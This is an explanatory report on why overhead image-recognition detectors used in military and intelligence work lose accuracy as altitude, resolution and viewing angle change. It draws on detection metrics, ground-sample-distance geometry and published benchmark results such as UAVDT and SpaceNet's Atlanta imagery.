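# Robustness of military image-recognition models to changes in altitude, resolution and viewing angle, and the role of varied training data

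## How models read overhead imagery, and what counts as an operating condition

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use computer vision models to find vehicles, aircraft, buildings and people in images from drones, aircraft and satellites. These models learn from example images and can fail on images taken from a higher altitude, at a lower resolution or from a different angle than the examples. The usual remedy is to train them on a larger and more varied set of images.

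A US Air Force test has become a standard example of the problem. In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described an experimental target-recognition model that did well when one sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When a different sensor viewed several missiles from nearly overhead, the model was right about 25% of the time. Simpson was more worried by the model's confidence, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*: "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time." He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

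The Air Force published no data set, sample size or report, so the case illustrates the problem but gives no reliable measure of its size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody outside the programme can tell how much of the drop came from the angle. The remark about confidence is also ambiguous, since the model may have had an average confidence of 90% or may have given high confidence to nine answers in ten. Later retellings make the case sound firmer than it is. In 2026 Air Force Times reported the 25% figure as a result "in real conditions", although Defense One had described a test.

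### From labelled images to a list of boxes

Most of the models discussed here are detectors, which mark where objects of given classes appear in an image and attach a confidence to each. In *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the task of detecting people as determining whether anyone is in the scene and, if so, where.

To prepare images for training, annotators draw a tight box around every object of interest and label it with a class name, such as "truck". Engineers then feed the images to a neural network, which treats each one as a grid of brightness values and passes it through many layers of arithmetic. The results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. These start out random or carried over from training on another image collection, and the network's first boxes are poor. A formula called the loss function measures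 the difference between the network's boxes and the annotators' boxes as a single number. The training software calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce this number, makes the adjustments, and moves on to the next batch of images. After many passes through the collection, the engineers freeze the weights. The model then applies the same arithmetic to every image, whether or not it resembles the training images.

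The model also learns from the parts of a training image that have no labelled box, because predicting a box there raises the loss. Collections therefore need pictures of things that look like a target but are not one. Such negative examples often matter as much as positive ones, according to *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), a paper by a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that analyses satellite and aerial imagery.

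Given a new image, the finished detector returns a list of boxes, each with its coordinates, a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. The detector calculates the confidence together with the box, without measuring how often it is right. The confidence can therefore differ from the measured success rate, as it apparently did in Simpson's case. Agreement between the two is called calibration. The user sets a confidence threshold and sees only the boxes that reach it.

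### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Testers score a detector by running it on images kept out of training and comparing its boxes with the annotators' boxes. The boxes almost never match exactly, so testers need a way to judge whether a prediction is close enough. They usually use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a truck's true box measures 20 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but sits 5 pixels too far along the truck's length, the boxes share 150 pixels and together cover 250, so the IoU is 0.6.

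*A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) describes how IoU is used to score detections. A box whose IoU exceeds a chosen threshold, often 0.5, is a true positive, or hit, and a box that falls short is a false positive, or false alarm. An object the detector fails to find is a false negative, or miss. A badly placed box therefore counts as two errors, a false alarm and a miss.

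Suppose a test image contains ten trucks, and the detector draws eight boxes at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Six boxes correctly mark trucks and two are false alarms, so the detector misses four trucks. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, here 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, here 6 out of 10, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.67. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average is, so a detector needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1 score.

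Moving the threshold changes all of these figures, though the detector itself stays the same:

| Confidence threshold | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Average precision (AP) condenses the table into one number. Testers plot precision against recall as the threshold falls and measure the area under the curve. With only these three thresholds, and with precision held level across each step, the area is 0.30 × 1.00 plus 0.30 × 0.75 plus 0.20 × 0.50, which is 0.625, or an AP of 62.5 on a scale of 100. The two trucks the detector never found add nothing to the area. A real calculation uses every distinct confidence score in the output as a threshold. When a detector handles several classes, testers average the AP over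 the classes and often call the result mean average precision.

Two AP figures are comparable only if the testers used the same IoU rule. Some studies accept any box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and report the result as AP50. The organisers of COCO, a widely used benchmark of everyday photographs, average AP over several IoU values from 0.5 to 0.95, as *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023) explains. This stricter rule gives lower numbers for the same detector. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that AP is meant for comparing algorithms and gives little information about how well a particular configuration performs. An analyst works at a single threshold, which corresponds to one row of the table.

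This list omits plain "accuracy" because it suits detectors badly. Calculating it would require counting all the places where the detector rightly drew no box, and an image has no natural number of those. Simpson's "accurate maybe about 25 percent" could therefore refer to precision, recall, or the share of image crops that the model labelled correctly. A precision of 25% would mean that three in four alarms are false, whereas a recall of 25% would mean that the detector misses three in four missiles.

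### What analysts use detectors for, and what errors cost them

Pierson describes two main uses. In change detection, software compares new images of an area with a baseline and flags differences, such as fresh construction. In persistent object monitoring, it follows vehicles, ships or missile launchers across places and times. In both, the detector makes a first pass over more imagery than people could search, and analysts judge what it flags. How specific the labels must be depends on the purpose. Much analysis only requires telling a tank from a truck, but targeting can require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, which takes finer labels and constant updating as an adversary modifies its equipment.

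Pierson also argues that the technology is mature and that the remaining barriers are mainly institutional. That judgement is in tension with Pierson's demand, in the same paper, that developers validate targeting models across sensors, conditions and time. A model can be mature for the imagery it was tested on but unproven for other imagery, and this seems to have been true of Simpson's model.

In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 finds two more trucks but adds six false alarms. That is worthwhile on one image, but across thousands of images a day it may give analysts more false alarms than they can handle. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a study from the research organisation RAND, examines this trade-off for any software that selects items for human review. Managers can measure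 the harm from a false alarm in wasted analyst time. The harm from a miss is hard to put a defensible figure on, because it depends on what the overlooked item would have changed. The study therefore uses a model that predicts how many useful items stay unfound for a given amount of review time, without assigning a value to each miss. In that model, under most conditions, the best threshold flags exactly as many items as the analysts can review. The study also constructs an example in which the less accurate of two systems is more useful.

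Model errors also affect how people search. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2021) at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, asked volunteers to look for a letter T among Ls with the help of simulated model output, which was correct in 50% to 95% of cases. When the output missed a T that was present, the volunteers did worse at every level of model accuracy. When no T was present, false alarms hurt their performance only at the highest accuracy. The team then repeated the experiment at 80% accuracy with a task closer to the work of nuclear inspectors, finding cooling towers in images, and this time false alarms also hurt performance. The team's explanation is that cooling towers are harder to identify than letters, so experience with the subject makes a difference. Military vehicles in overhead images are presumably closer to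 the cooling towers in difficulty, in which case false alarms would make analysts less accurate as well as waste their time.

### Sensor, target and environment

Any such score measures a detector's performance on a particular set of images, and it may not hold when the circumstances in which the images were taken change. Engineers call these circumstances operating conditions. The term became common through MSTAR, a US radar programme of the 1990s. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) noted in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that recognition based on measured examples works only in the situations those examples cover.

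*The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, from an Air Force Research Laboratory project on radar target recognition, divides operating conditions into sensing, target and environment. For overhead imagery generally, the sensing group includes the type of sensor and its altitude, resolution, noise and viewing angle. The target group covers the object's type and state, such as which version of a tank it is, whether its turret is turned or a hatch is open, and whether the crew has added fuel barrels or extra armour. The environment group covers light, weather, season, terrain and surrounding clutter.

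The grouping lets testers hold one kind of condition constant while they vary another. Wise and colleagues supply a deliberately narrow training set of 72 radar images of a single T-72 tank and 72 of empty background. Every tank image was taken at a depression angle (the angle of the sensor's line of sight below the horizontal) of 17 degrees. Their ten ready-made test missions vary the vehicles and the background but keep the depression angle between 15 and 17 degrees, so they don't test how well a model handles steeper views.

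Other researchers group operating conditions slightly differently. Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon (2007), in *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment*, keep the same three groups for optical, infrared and radar sensors and add a fourth, the training of the algorithm, which describes the model's history rather than the circumstances of the image. *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection* (2026), a simulation study of an airborne camera, uses scene, atmosphere and sensor. Like Wise and colleagues, it puts viewing angle under sensor. Aviation engineers have a related idea, the operational domain, which *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes as a specification of all the operating conditions that a product's designers can foresee. The product must meet that specification.

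This report is mainly concerned with altitude, resolution and viewing angle. All three are sensor conditions, and a drone can change all of them within a single flight. The report considers light, weather, terrain and the state of the target where they combine with these three, as they often do. Nguyen and colleagues point out that greater altitude lowers resolution and raises the risk that something blocks the view or that the air distorts it. In Simpson's case, the new sensor and the steeper view were sensor conditions, while the number of missiles was a target condition.

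Look angle is the angle between the camera's line of sight and straight down. A view at 0° is called nadir, and views at large look angles are called oblique or off-nadir. Ground sample distance (GSD) is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller GSD means finer detail. It depends on the camera as well as the altitude. Nguyen and colleagues give a GSD of 15 centimetres for Gorgon Stare, a US surveillance system that flew on a drone at 7,000 metres, and 20 centimetres for a small fixed-wing aircraft at 400 metres. A car 4.5 metres long would span 30 pixels in images from the higher aircraft and about 22 in images from the lower one.

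A domain shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. Radar researchers also use the term "OC gap", where OC stands for operating conditions. Stephens, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance*, studied such gaps by making the sensor's direction and depression angle differ between training and test. Moving from ground-level to aerial photographs is an extreme example of domain shift. Nguyen and colleagues report that the detector Cascade R-CNN scored 50% lower on a set of drone images than on standard ground-level collections, and that the related Faster R-CNN scored 30% lower on a set of images of very small, distant people. They attribute the drops to domain shift, but that is probably only part of the explanation, because many of the people in the second set are less than 20 pixels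 in size and would be hard to find even for a detector trained only on such images.

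## How altitude and resolution change what the model sees

The number of pixels that an object covers depends on the altitude, the lens and the sensor, and simple geometry gives the figure. Light from the ground crosses in the lens and lands on the sensor, which sits behind the lens at a distance called the focal length. One pixel and the strip of ground it records form the bases of two triangles that meet at the lens. The triangles have the same shape, so the strip's width relates to the altitude as the pixel's width (the pixel pitch) relates to the focal length. This gives the formula:

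GSD = altitude × pixel pitch ÷ focal length

A camera with pixels 3 micrometres wide and a 9-millimetre lens has a ground sample distance (GSD) of 100 × 0.000003 ÷ 0.009 = 0.033 metres, or 3.3 centimetres, at an altitude of 100 metres. At 500 metres, its GSD is 16.7 centimetres. A vehicle 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide therefore shrinks from about 135 by 54 pixels to about 27 by 11. Because its length and width in the image both fall to a fifth, the number of pixels on the vehicle falls to a twenty-fifth, from about 7,300 to about 290.

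Altitude alone does not determine the image, because a longer lens cancels the effect of a greater height:

| Altitude | Focal length | GSD | Length of a 4.5 m vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 9 mm | 3.3 cm | 135 pixels |
| 500 m | 9 mm | 16.7 cm | 27 pixels |
| 500 m | 45 mm | 3.3 cm | 135 pixels |

This is how Gorgon Stare could record finer detail from 7,000 metres than a small aircraft did from 400. A satellite 500 kilometres up with the same 3-micrometre pixels would need a focal length of 5 metres to reach a GSD of 30 centimetres. *You Only Look Twice* (Van Etten, 2018) gives 30 centimetres as the GSD of the sharpest commercial satellite imagery of the time, and 3 to 4 metres for Planet's satellites. The formula assumes a camera pointing straight down. In an oblique view, the distance to the object replaces the altitude, so the GSD varies across the image.

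Software can shrink objects further. Many detectors accept only images of a fixed size, so engineers must either cut up larger images or shrink them. Van Etten shrank an overhead image 4,000 pixels wide to the 416 pixels that a standard detector expected, which left each car at most a few pixels long. The detector found none of the 1,142 cars. Cutting the image into overlapping tiles keeps every pixel but requires running the detector many times.

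### Blur, noise and haze

Two images with the same GSD can hold very different amounts of detail. A lens spreads each point of light into a small spot, and if that spot is wider than a pixel, neighbouring pixels record nearly the same thing. *Automated Aerial Animal Detection When Spatial Resolution Conditions Are Varied* (2021) tested a detector on drone images of cattle, sheep and dogs that had been degraded to imitate satellite telescopes. At a GSD of 0.5 metres, the detector's mean average precision was 52% lower for a simulated Cassegrain telescope, in which a small mirror blocks the centre of the opening, than for a simulated telescope with a clear circular opening.

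The aircraft's movement also blurs the image. At 50 metres per second, an aircraft travels 5 centimetres during a one-millisecond exposure. This smears the image over one and a half pixels at a GSD of 3.3 centimetres, but only a third of a pixel at 16.7 centimetres. Low, fast flights can therefore lose some of the detail that their fine GSD would otherwise provide.

Noise is random variation in the recorded brightness, and it grows relative to the signal when a pixel collects little light. Smaller pixels give a finer GSD, but they collect fewer photons, as Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah (2026) point out in *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling*. Haze weakens the light from the ground and adds scattered light. If a vehicle has a brightness of 120 against ground at 80, and haze halves both and then adds 60, the camera records 120 against 100, which is half the contrast at the same GSD. A higher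 camera usually has more air, and therefore more haze, between it and the ground.

*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) separates these effects for ship detection. Its experimenters started from satellite images with a GSD of 50 centimetres and more than 24,000 labelled ships, and simulated coarser, blurrier and noisier versions. They trained a fresh detector for each version, so unfamiliar images cannot explain the losses. One of the three detectors, YOLOv5s, had these AP50 scores:

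| Simulated image | GSD 100 cm | GSD 200 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blur and noise | 38.3 | 32.0 |
| Severe blur | 32.7 | 25.6 |
| Severe noise | 33.1 | 22.7 |
| Severe blur and noise | 23.0 | 16.6 |

Severe noise lowered scores by about 5 points at the finer GSD and 9 at the coarser one, so the effect of noise depends on resolution. Moderate blur or noise made little difference. Each score comes from a single training run, and the harder of two neighbouring settings sometimes scores a few points higher, so only the large gaps are reliable.

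In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army researcher, tested how much detail people need to interpret a target in an image. He measured detail as the number of pairs of dark and light stripes that the imaging device could just separate across the target's narrowest dimension. To have a 50% chance of success, observers needed about one pair to notice a target, four to recognise its class and 6.4 to identify the model. A digital camera needs at least two pixels per pair, so these thresholds, known as the Johnson criteria, correspond to roughly 2, 8 and 13 pixels. The vehicle in the example is 11 pixels wide from 500 metres, enough for an observer to recognise a truck but not to name the model. Johnson's figures are for human observers, and a network may need more or fewer pixels.

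The National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS) rates an image from 0 to 9 by what an analyst can do with it. At level 2 an analyst can detect large hangars, at level 6 the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck, and at level 9 a vehicle's registration number. Halving the ground sample distance (GSD) raises the rating by about one level if sharpness and noise stay the same. Blur and haze lower the rating, so NIIRS is a better guide to usable detail than GSD alone.

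### Unfamiliar size and lost detail

A detector can fail on images from a higher altitude for two reasons. The object may appear at a size missing from the training images, although enough detail remains to recognise it. Resizing the image or adding training examples at that size can fix this. Alternatively, the image may contain too little detail to recognise the object, and no training set can restore the missing detail.

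Van Etten's experiment separates the effect of lost detail from that of unfamiliar object size. Van Etten took aerial photographs with a GSD of 15 centimetres, then blurred and shrank them to twelve coarser resolutions, down to 3 metres. The test area in Utah was separate from the training areas and contained almost 20,000 cars. Van Etten first trained one model at 30 centimetres and ran it on every resolution. Its F1 score was 0.9 at 30 centimetres and fell rapidly on coarser images. It also fell somewhat on the 15-centimetre images. Because these contain more detail than the training images, the drop can be explained by the cars' unfamiliar size but not by lost detail.

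Van Etten then trained a separate model for each of the thirteen resolutions, so that each model was used to the size of the cars and only the loss of detail could hurt it. These models did far better on coarse images. The F1 score fell only from 0.92 to 0.87 as the GSD went from 15 to 60 centimetres and a car shrank from 20 pixels to 5. It then fell about two and a half times as steeply, reaching 0.27 at 3 metres, where a car covers a single pixel. For these cars, unfamiliar size explains most of the failure down to about 5 pixels, and lost detail is the main cause below that.

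The 5-pixel figure comes from a test under favourable conditions. The model only had to find cars, not distinguish between types, and a box needed an IoU of just 0.25 to count as a hit. Van Etten also reused the labels from the sharp original images. Annotators could hardly have drawn them on real 2.4-metre images, so a team with only coarse imagery would struggle to build the same training set.

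Harder tasks need more pixels. Shermeyer and Van Etten (2018), in *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery*, trained detectors on five classes of vehicles, boats and aircraft, again with a new model for each resolution. Scores improved markedly once an object was more than about 20 pixels across. Ciolino and Maddox (2024), in *From Pixels to Planes*, tested 120 civilian, military and museum aircraft and concluded that accurate detection of most of them needs a GSD of 0.86 metres or finer, particularly for wingspans under 20 metres. A 20-metre wingspan covers 23 pixels at that GSD.

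The GSD formula converts such thresholds into altitudes. The example camera reaches Van Etten's 60-centimetre threshold at 1,800 metres, while a 4.5-metre vehicle spans only 20 pixels at 675 metres. Above the relevant altitude, more training images from that camera would bring diminishing returns, and a longer lens would help more. That altitude depends on the label as well as the object, because the shape that distinguishes a tank from a truck is still visible at resolutions too coarse to show the features that distinguish a T-72 from a T-90.

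Some tasks barely depend on fine detail. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a benchmark for models that analyse satellite images, used artificially coarsened images to test models trained at the original resolution. Scores tended to fall, but the effect was small on some data sets.

Resizing works only if someone knows the ground sample distance (GSD), the width of ground that each pixel covers. Software can then scale each image so that objects appear at the size the model learned, or reject detections whose size on the ground is impossible. Van Etten trained one model on objects of every size, and it mistook highways for runways, because a runway in a shrunken image looks like a highway in a full-size one. Running one detector on tiles 200 metres wide for vehicles and buildings, and another on tiles 2,500 metres wide for airports, gave far better results. But *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021),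 which describes the widely used DOTA collection, reports the GSD for only 30% of the images. The known values for its Google Earth images range from 0.1 to 4.5 metres, so a 4.5-metre car could be 45 pixels long in one image and a single pixel in another. The paper suggests that a trained model could estimate the missing values.

### Enlarging and sharpening coarse images

Super-resolution software learns from pairs of coarse and sharp images to turn a coarse image into a finer one, but it can't determine exactly what detail was lost. Suppose one coarse pixel with a brightness of 100 covers four fine pixels. All four could have been 100, or two could have been 40 and two 160. Both patterns average 100, so the coarse image cannot show which was there. The software picks the pattern that is most likely given its training data.

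Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah coarsened satellite images by averaging blocks of pixels, then restored them with a trained network. They found that at least 99.7% of the network's squared error could not have been corrected using the coarse images. They caution that this share may be lower for real cameras, whose blur and noise are less predictable than in their simulation.

In another experiment, the same researchers reduced the resolution of images fourfold and enlarged them again in two ways, by repeating each pixel, which looks blocky, and by interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels smoothly. A land-use classifier trained on sharp images got 11.5% of the blocky images right and 81.1% of the smooth ones. Both versions came from the same coarse pixels, so the gap was due to how the images looked. When the researchers retrained a whole network on each kind of image, accuracy was between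 97.5% and 98.6% for every kind, including the blocky one. Retraining therefore recovered almost all the lost accuracy, though recognising broad types of land use requires much less detail than finding a vehicle.

In the same comparison with a classifier trained on sharp images, learned super-resolution changed accuracy by −0.3 to +3.1 percentage points relative to plain interpolation. Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah conclude that most of the benefit comes from matching the image to the model's input resolution, which interpolation already does.

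This helps to explain the more encouraging results of Shermeyer and Van Etten, who trained detectors on both original and super-resolved satellite images. The table gives the scores of their better detector, called YOLT, with the best super-resolved result at each resolution:

| GSD | Average small vehicle | AP, original images | AP, best super-resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 16 pixels | 53 | 60 |
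| 60 cm | 8 pixels | 49 | 59 |
| 120 cm | 4 pixels | 41 | 41 |
| 240 cm | 2 pixels | 21 | 25 |
| 480 cm | 1 pixel | 11 | 13 |

Super-resolution helped most where the images were already fairly sharp. For YOLT, only the rise from 49 to 59 clearly exceeds the statistical error. SSD, a weaker detector, gained more, rising from 30 to 41 on the sharpest images and from 0 to 8 on the coarsest. YOLT scored 11 on the same coarse originals, so those images must have contained some usable information that SSD could not extract at that size. Enlargement alone may therefore account for much of SSD's gain. Shermeyer and Van Etten did not compare the super-resolved images with originals enlarged by ordinary interpolation, so their results cannot show whether it does.

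*Adaptive and Detection-Aware Super-Resolution for Small Object Detection* (2026) shows with everyday photographs that better-looking images do not guarantee better detection. Super-resolution can also cause false alarms in change detection. Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah tested pairs of images of an unchanged scene that differed only in noise or compression. Super-resolution increased the differences by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, whereas interpolation reduced them. When compressed images were enlarged fourfold, a change detector raised false alarms on 5.8% to 8.8% of unchanged patches after super-resolution and on 3.2% after interpolation. An analyst looking for new construction would have to check the extra alarms.

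The limit is clearest for targets smaller than a pixel. *Beyond Visual Fidelity* (2026) discusses dead trees with crowns 5 to 10 metres wide in satellite images with a GSD of 10 metres. Each tree blends with its surroundings into one pixel value, and it can be impossible to recover the tree's true position within the pixel.

### Altitude and view in drone footage

Coarsening an image by computer changes one condition at a time. Real flights change several together, which makes their results more realistic but harder to interpret. UAVDT, a public benchmark of vehicles in drone video, is a useful case because its makers labelled the frames by altitude, camera view and light. Wu, Suresh and colleagues (2019), in *Delving into Robust Object Detection from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a team that included the US Army Research Laboratory, trained a Faster R-CNN detector on it as a baseline for their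 own method. The baseline had an overall AP of 45.6, with large differences between conditions:

| Altitude | AP | Camera view | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.1 | Side | 68.0 |
| Medium | 49.7 | Front | 53.3 |
| High | 18.7 | From above | 27.1 |

The detector was trained on the benchmark's own drone footage, so unfamiliarity with aerial images does not explain this. The more likely causes are small object size and lost detail, together with any shortage of high-altitude training examples.

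The scoring rule probably contributes too. Wu and colleagues required an IoU of 0.7, which is hard to reach with small boxes. If a predicted box is the right size but 5 pixels too far along a vehicle's length, the IoU is 0.93 for a vehicle 135 pixels long and 0.69 for one 27 pixels long. The first box therefore counts as a hit, while the second counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

The altitude scores also do not measure the effect of altitude alone. Wu and colleagues note that more view angles appear as a drone climbs, and that wider views often contain denser groups of objects. Suppose, for illustration, that altitude had no effect and that a detector scored 60 on side views and 20 on views from above. If nine in ten low-altitude frames were side views and nine in ten high-altitude frames were views from above, the detector would score roughly 56 at low altitude and 24 at high altitude,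 a gap of 32 points caused entirely by the change in view. Wu and colleagues report altitude and view separately, without a score for each combination, so readers cannot tell from their figures how much of the drop is due to each. The next section covers an attempt to separate the two effects for buildings, using a resolution control in the SpaceNet satellite data.

### How general the losses are

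Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Is in the Geometry*, collected results from 67 papers on aerial, satellite and ground-level imagery to see whether such losses are typical. To study image conditions, they used papers that tested several methods under an easier and a harder condition. They divided each method's score under the harder condition by its score under the easier one and called the result retention. A retention of 0.27 means the method kept 27% of its score. They compared methods only within the same paper to avoid mixing data sets and scoring rules.

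Angelidis and colleagues found 19 such comparisons in which the harder condition made results worse overall. Accuracy fell in 315 of the 318 evaluations in those comparisons. The harder conditions include smaller objects, different views and longer tracking times as well as altitude. Two more comparisons, reported separately, went the other way. Including them brings the total to 333 evaluations, of which at least 94% lost accuracy. Some of the values came from charts. With values from printed tables alone, accuracy fell in 118 of 120 evaluations in the comparisons that worsened overall.

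The evaluations are also not fully independent. For example, the altitude result for UAVDT, a median retention of 0.27, comes from nine configurations in a single paper by Wu and colleagues. Angelidis and colleagues acknowledge that they selected papers rather than including all of them, and that people who build benchmarks tend to look for weaknesses. The analysis is therefore good evidence of the direction of the effect but weaker evidence of its size.

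Other altitude results in the collection show smaller losses, and in one case the loss came from flying lower. Systems that recognise the same person in different images kept 65% of their score when the camera rose from 15 to 120 metres. Systems that match a drone photograph to a satellite image of the same place kept 76% of their score when the drone's altitude dropped from 300 to 150 metres, presumably because the lower view resembles the satellite image less.

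The clearest exception for altitude is SeaDronesSee, a set of drone images taken over water. Detectors did best in its highest altitude band, with a median retention of 1.41. Angelidis and colleagues point out that the view angle and the mix of object classes also changed with altitude, so the result does not show that height helped. The other exception is UAVDT, where detection scores were higher at night than by day, although tracking was worse at night.

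For *WildBox*, Shukla, Meier and colleagues (2026) compiled drone video of zebras, elephants, rhinos and other savanna animals, filmed from measured altitudes of 3 to 80 metres. They trained a detector to draw both two-dimensional and three-dimensional boxes around the animals, then compared its results with records from 13 flights. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

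Recall for the two-dimensional boxes did not fall with altitude. The correlation was +0.41, too weak to be statistically significant with so few flights. The animals' apparent size in pixels correlated more strongly with recall (+0.69), and digital zoom was also associated with higher recall. This is unsurprising because, under the GSD formula, altitude is only one of the factors that determine apparent size. The median animal was about 130 pixels across, far larger than the sizes at which too little detail remained in the vehicle experiments. Recall also does not measure false alarms, and this calculation included boxes of any confidence and any class.

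Among animals that the detector found, the share with a usable three-dimensional box fell as altitude rose, with a correlation of −0.66. To produce such a box, the model must estimate distance from a single image, which was by far its largest source of error. The species differed between flights, so these correlations do not isolate the effect of altitude. They do suggest that a detector may still find its targets at altitudes too high for estimating their position and shape.

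## How viewing angle changes what the model sees

A camera pointing straight down records roofs, vehicle decks and the tops of people's heads. As the camera tilts, the sides of objects come into view and their tops appear smaller. From above, a tank is roughly a rectangle with a gun barrel, while a low side view shows its wheels, tracks and turret in profile. Few of the patterns a network learns from one view may appear in the other. Tilting also reduces the detail in the image, hides part of the ground and changes the apparent lighting.

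### The geometry of a tilted view

When an aircraft keeps its altitude over flat ground and tilts its camera from straight down to a look angle θ, the distance to the ground at the centre of the image grows from the altitude to the altitude divided by cos θ. By the GSD formula, each pixel then covers 1/cos θ times as much ground from left to right. From near to far, the line of sight also meets the ground at a slant, which stretches each pixel's patch by another factor of 1/cos θ, so the GSD in that direction grows as 1/cos² θ.

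The table applies these formulas to the example camera from the previous section, at an altitude of 100 metres. The last column gives the apparent shift of the top of a building 10 metres tall:

| Look angle | GSD across the view | GSD along the view | Shift of a 10 m rooftop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.3 cm | 3.3 cm | 0 m |
| 30° | 3.8 cm | 4.4 cm | 5.8 m |
| 45° | 4.7 cm | 6.7 cm | 10.0 m |
| 60° | 6.7 cm | 13.3 cm | 17.3 m |

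At 60°, the GSD is twice as large across the view and four times as large along it. A 4.5-metre vehicle pointing away from the camera shrinks from 135 pixels long to about 34. If it is 2 metres tall, its rear adds about 26 pixels. The vehicle covers fewer pixels overall, and over 40% of them show a surface that never appears in images taken from directly overhead.

The formulas are only approximate for satellites, because the Earth's curvature makes the line of sight meet the ground at a shallower angle than it would if the ground were flat. In the satellite images of Atlanta described below, the GSD more than triples, from just under 0.5 metres at 7.8° to 1.67 metres at 54°. The flat-ground formulas predict that it would grow by a factor of 1.7 across the view and 2.8 along it.

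The rooftop shift in the table occurs because an image does not record how far each point is from the camera. The top of a wall lands on the same pixel as the ground behind the building at a distance of the wall's height times tan θ. Tall structures therefore seem to lean away from the camera and hide the ground they lean over. At 60°, a car parked close behind a 10-metre building is invisible, however well the detector has been trained.

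The lean can also be useful. *ObliCity* (2026), a benchmark for correcting roof displacement, notes that oblique images show façades, from which software can work out a building's height. When *TellusLoom* (2026) removed the oblique views from simulated training scenes, a model's average error in estimating height grew by only 0.05 metres over all the test imagery, but by 2.8 metres for buildings at least 40 metres tall. An overall score can therefore obscure a large loss of accuracy on the few objects for which the missing views matter most.

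The lighting in an image depends on the direction of the view as well as its steepness, so two images with the same look angle and GSD can look very different. A camera facing the sun records the shaded sides of objects and may pick up glare from water, glass or metal. With the sun behind it, the camera records the lit sides.

### Twenty-seven views of Atlanta

The effect of angle is hard to measure with ordinary image collections, because images taken from different angles usually also show different places on different days. *SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using images that the WorldView-2 satellite took of Atlanta in a single five-minute pass on 22 December 2009. The satellite photographed the same 665 square kilometres 27 times, at look angles from 7.8° to 54°, while the buildings, the weather and the sun's position hardly changed. Expert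 annotators outlined 126,747 buildings.

The team divided the images into three groups: 11 near-nadir views (up to about 25°), 7 off-nadir views (about 25° to 40°) and 9 very oblique views (above 40°). They trained one model on each group and another on all 27 views, then tested every model on parts of the city not used in training. The table gives the F1 scores for their best model, TernausNet, which marks the pixels that belong to buildings. A predicted outline counted as correct only if its IoU was above 0.5.

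| Test views | Trained on all views | Trained near nadir | Trained off-nadir | Trained very oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near nadir | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Off-nadir | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Very oblique | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The model trained on near-nadir views scored 0.59 on those views but 0.04 on very oblique ones, where it found almost nothing. A model trained on very oblique views scored 0.27 on the same images. On these figures, unfamiliarity with the angle accounts for 0.23 of the 0.55 that the near-nadir model lost, and the remaining 0.32 reflects how much harder the oblique images are.

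Training on harder views did not guarantee good results on easier ones. The model trained only on very oblique views scored just 0.13 near nadir, although those images are the sharpest and least obstructed in the collection. Simpson's missile-recognition model also failed when the view changed from oblique to nearly overhead. The detector that Wu and colleagues trained on drone video scored lowest on views from above, so overhead views are not always easier.

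The model trained on all views had by far the best average score. On off-nadir images it scored within 0.01 of the model trained only on those images, and on near-nadir images it slightly beat the model trained only on those. On very oblique images, however, it scored 0.22, compared with 0.27 for the model trained only on that view, so the latter would be better for a user who receives only very oblique images.

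The comparison between broad and narrow training confounds the diversity of the training set with its size. The all-view model learned from 27 images of each place and the narrow models from 11, 7 or 9, so its training set was both more varied and about two and a half to four times as large. The average scores cannot show how much each difference contributed, but one pair of results separates them fairly well. On very oblique views, the model trained on near-nadir images scored 0.04 and the model trained on very oblique images scored 0.27, even though the near-nadir set was slightly larger. In that case, having images from the right angles mattered far more than having a few more images.

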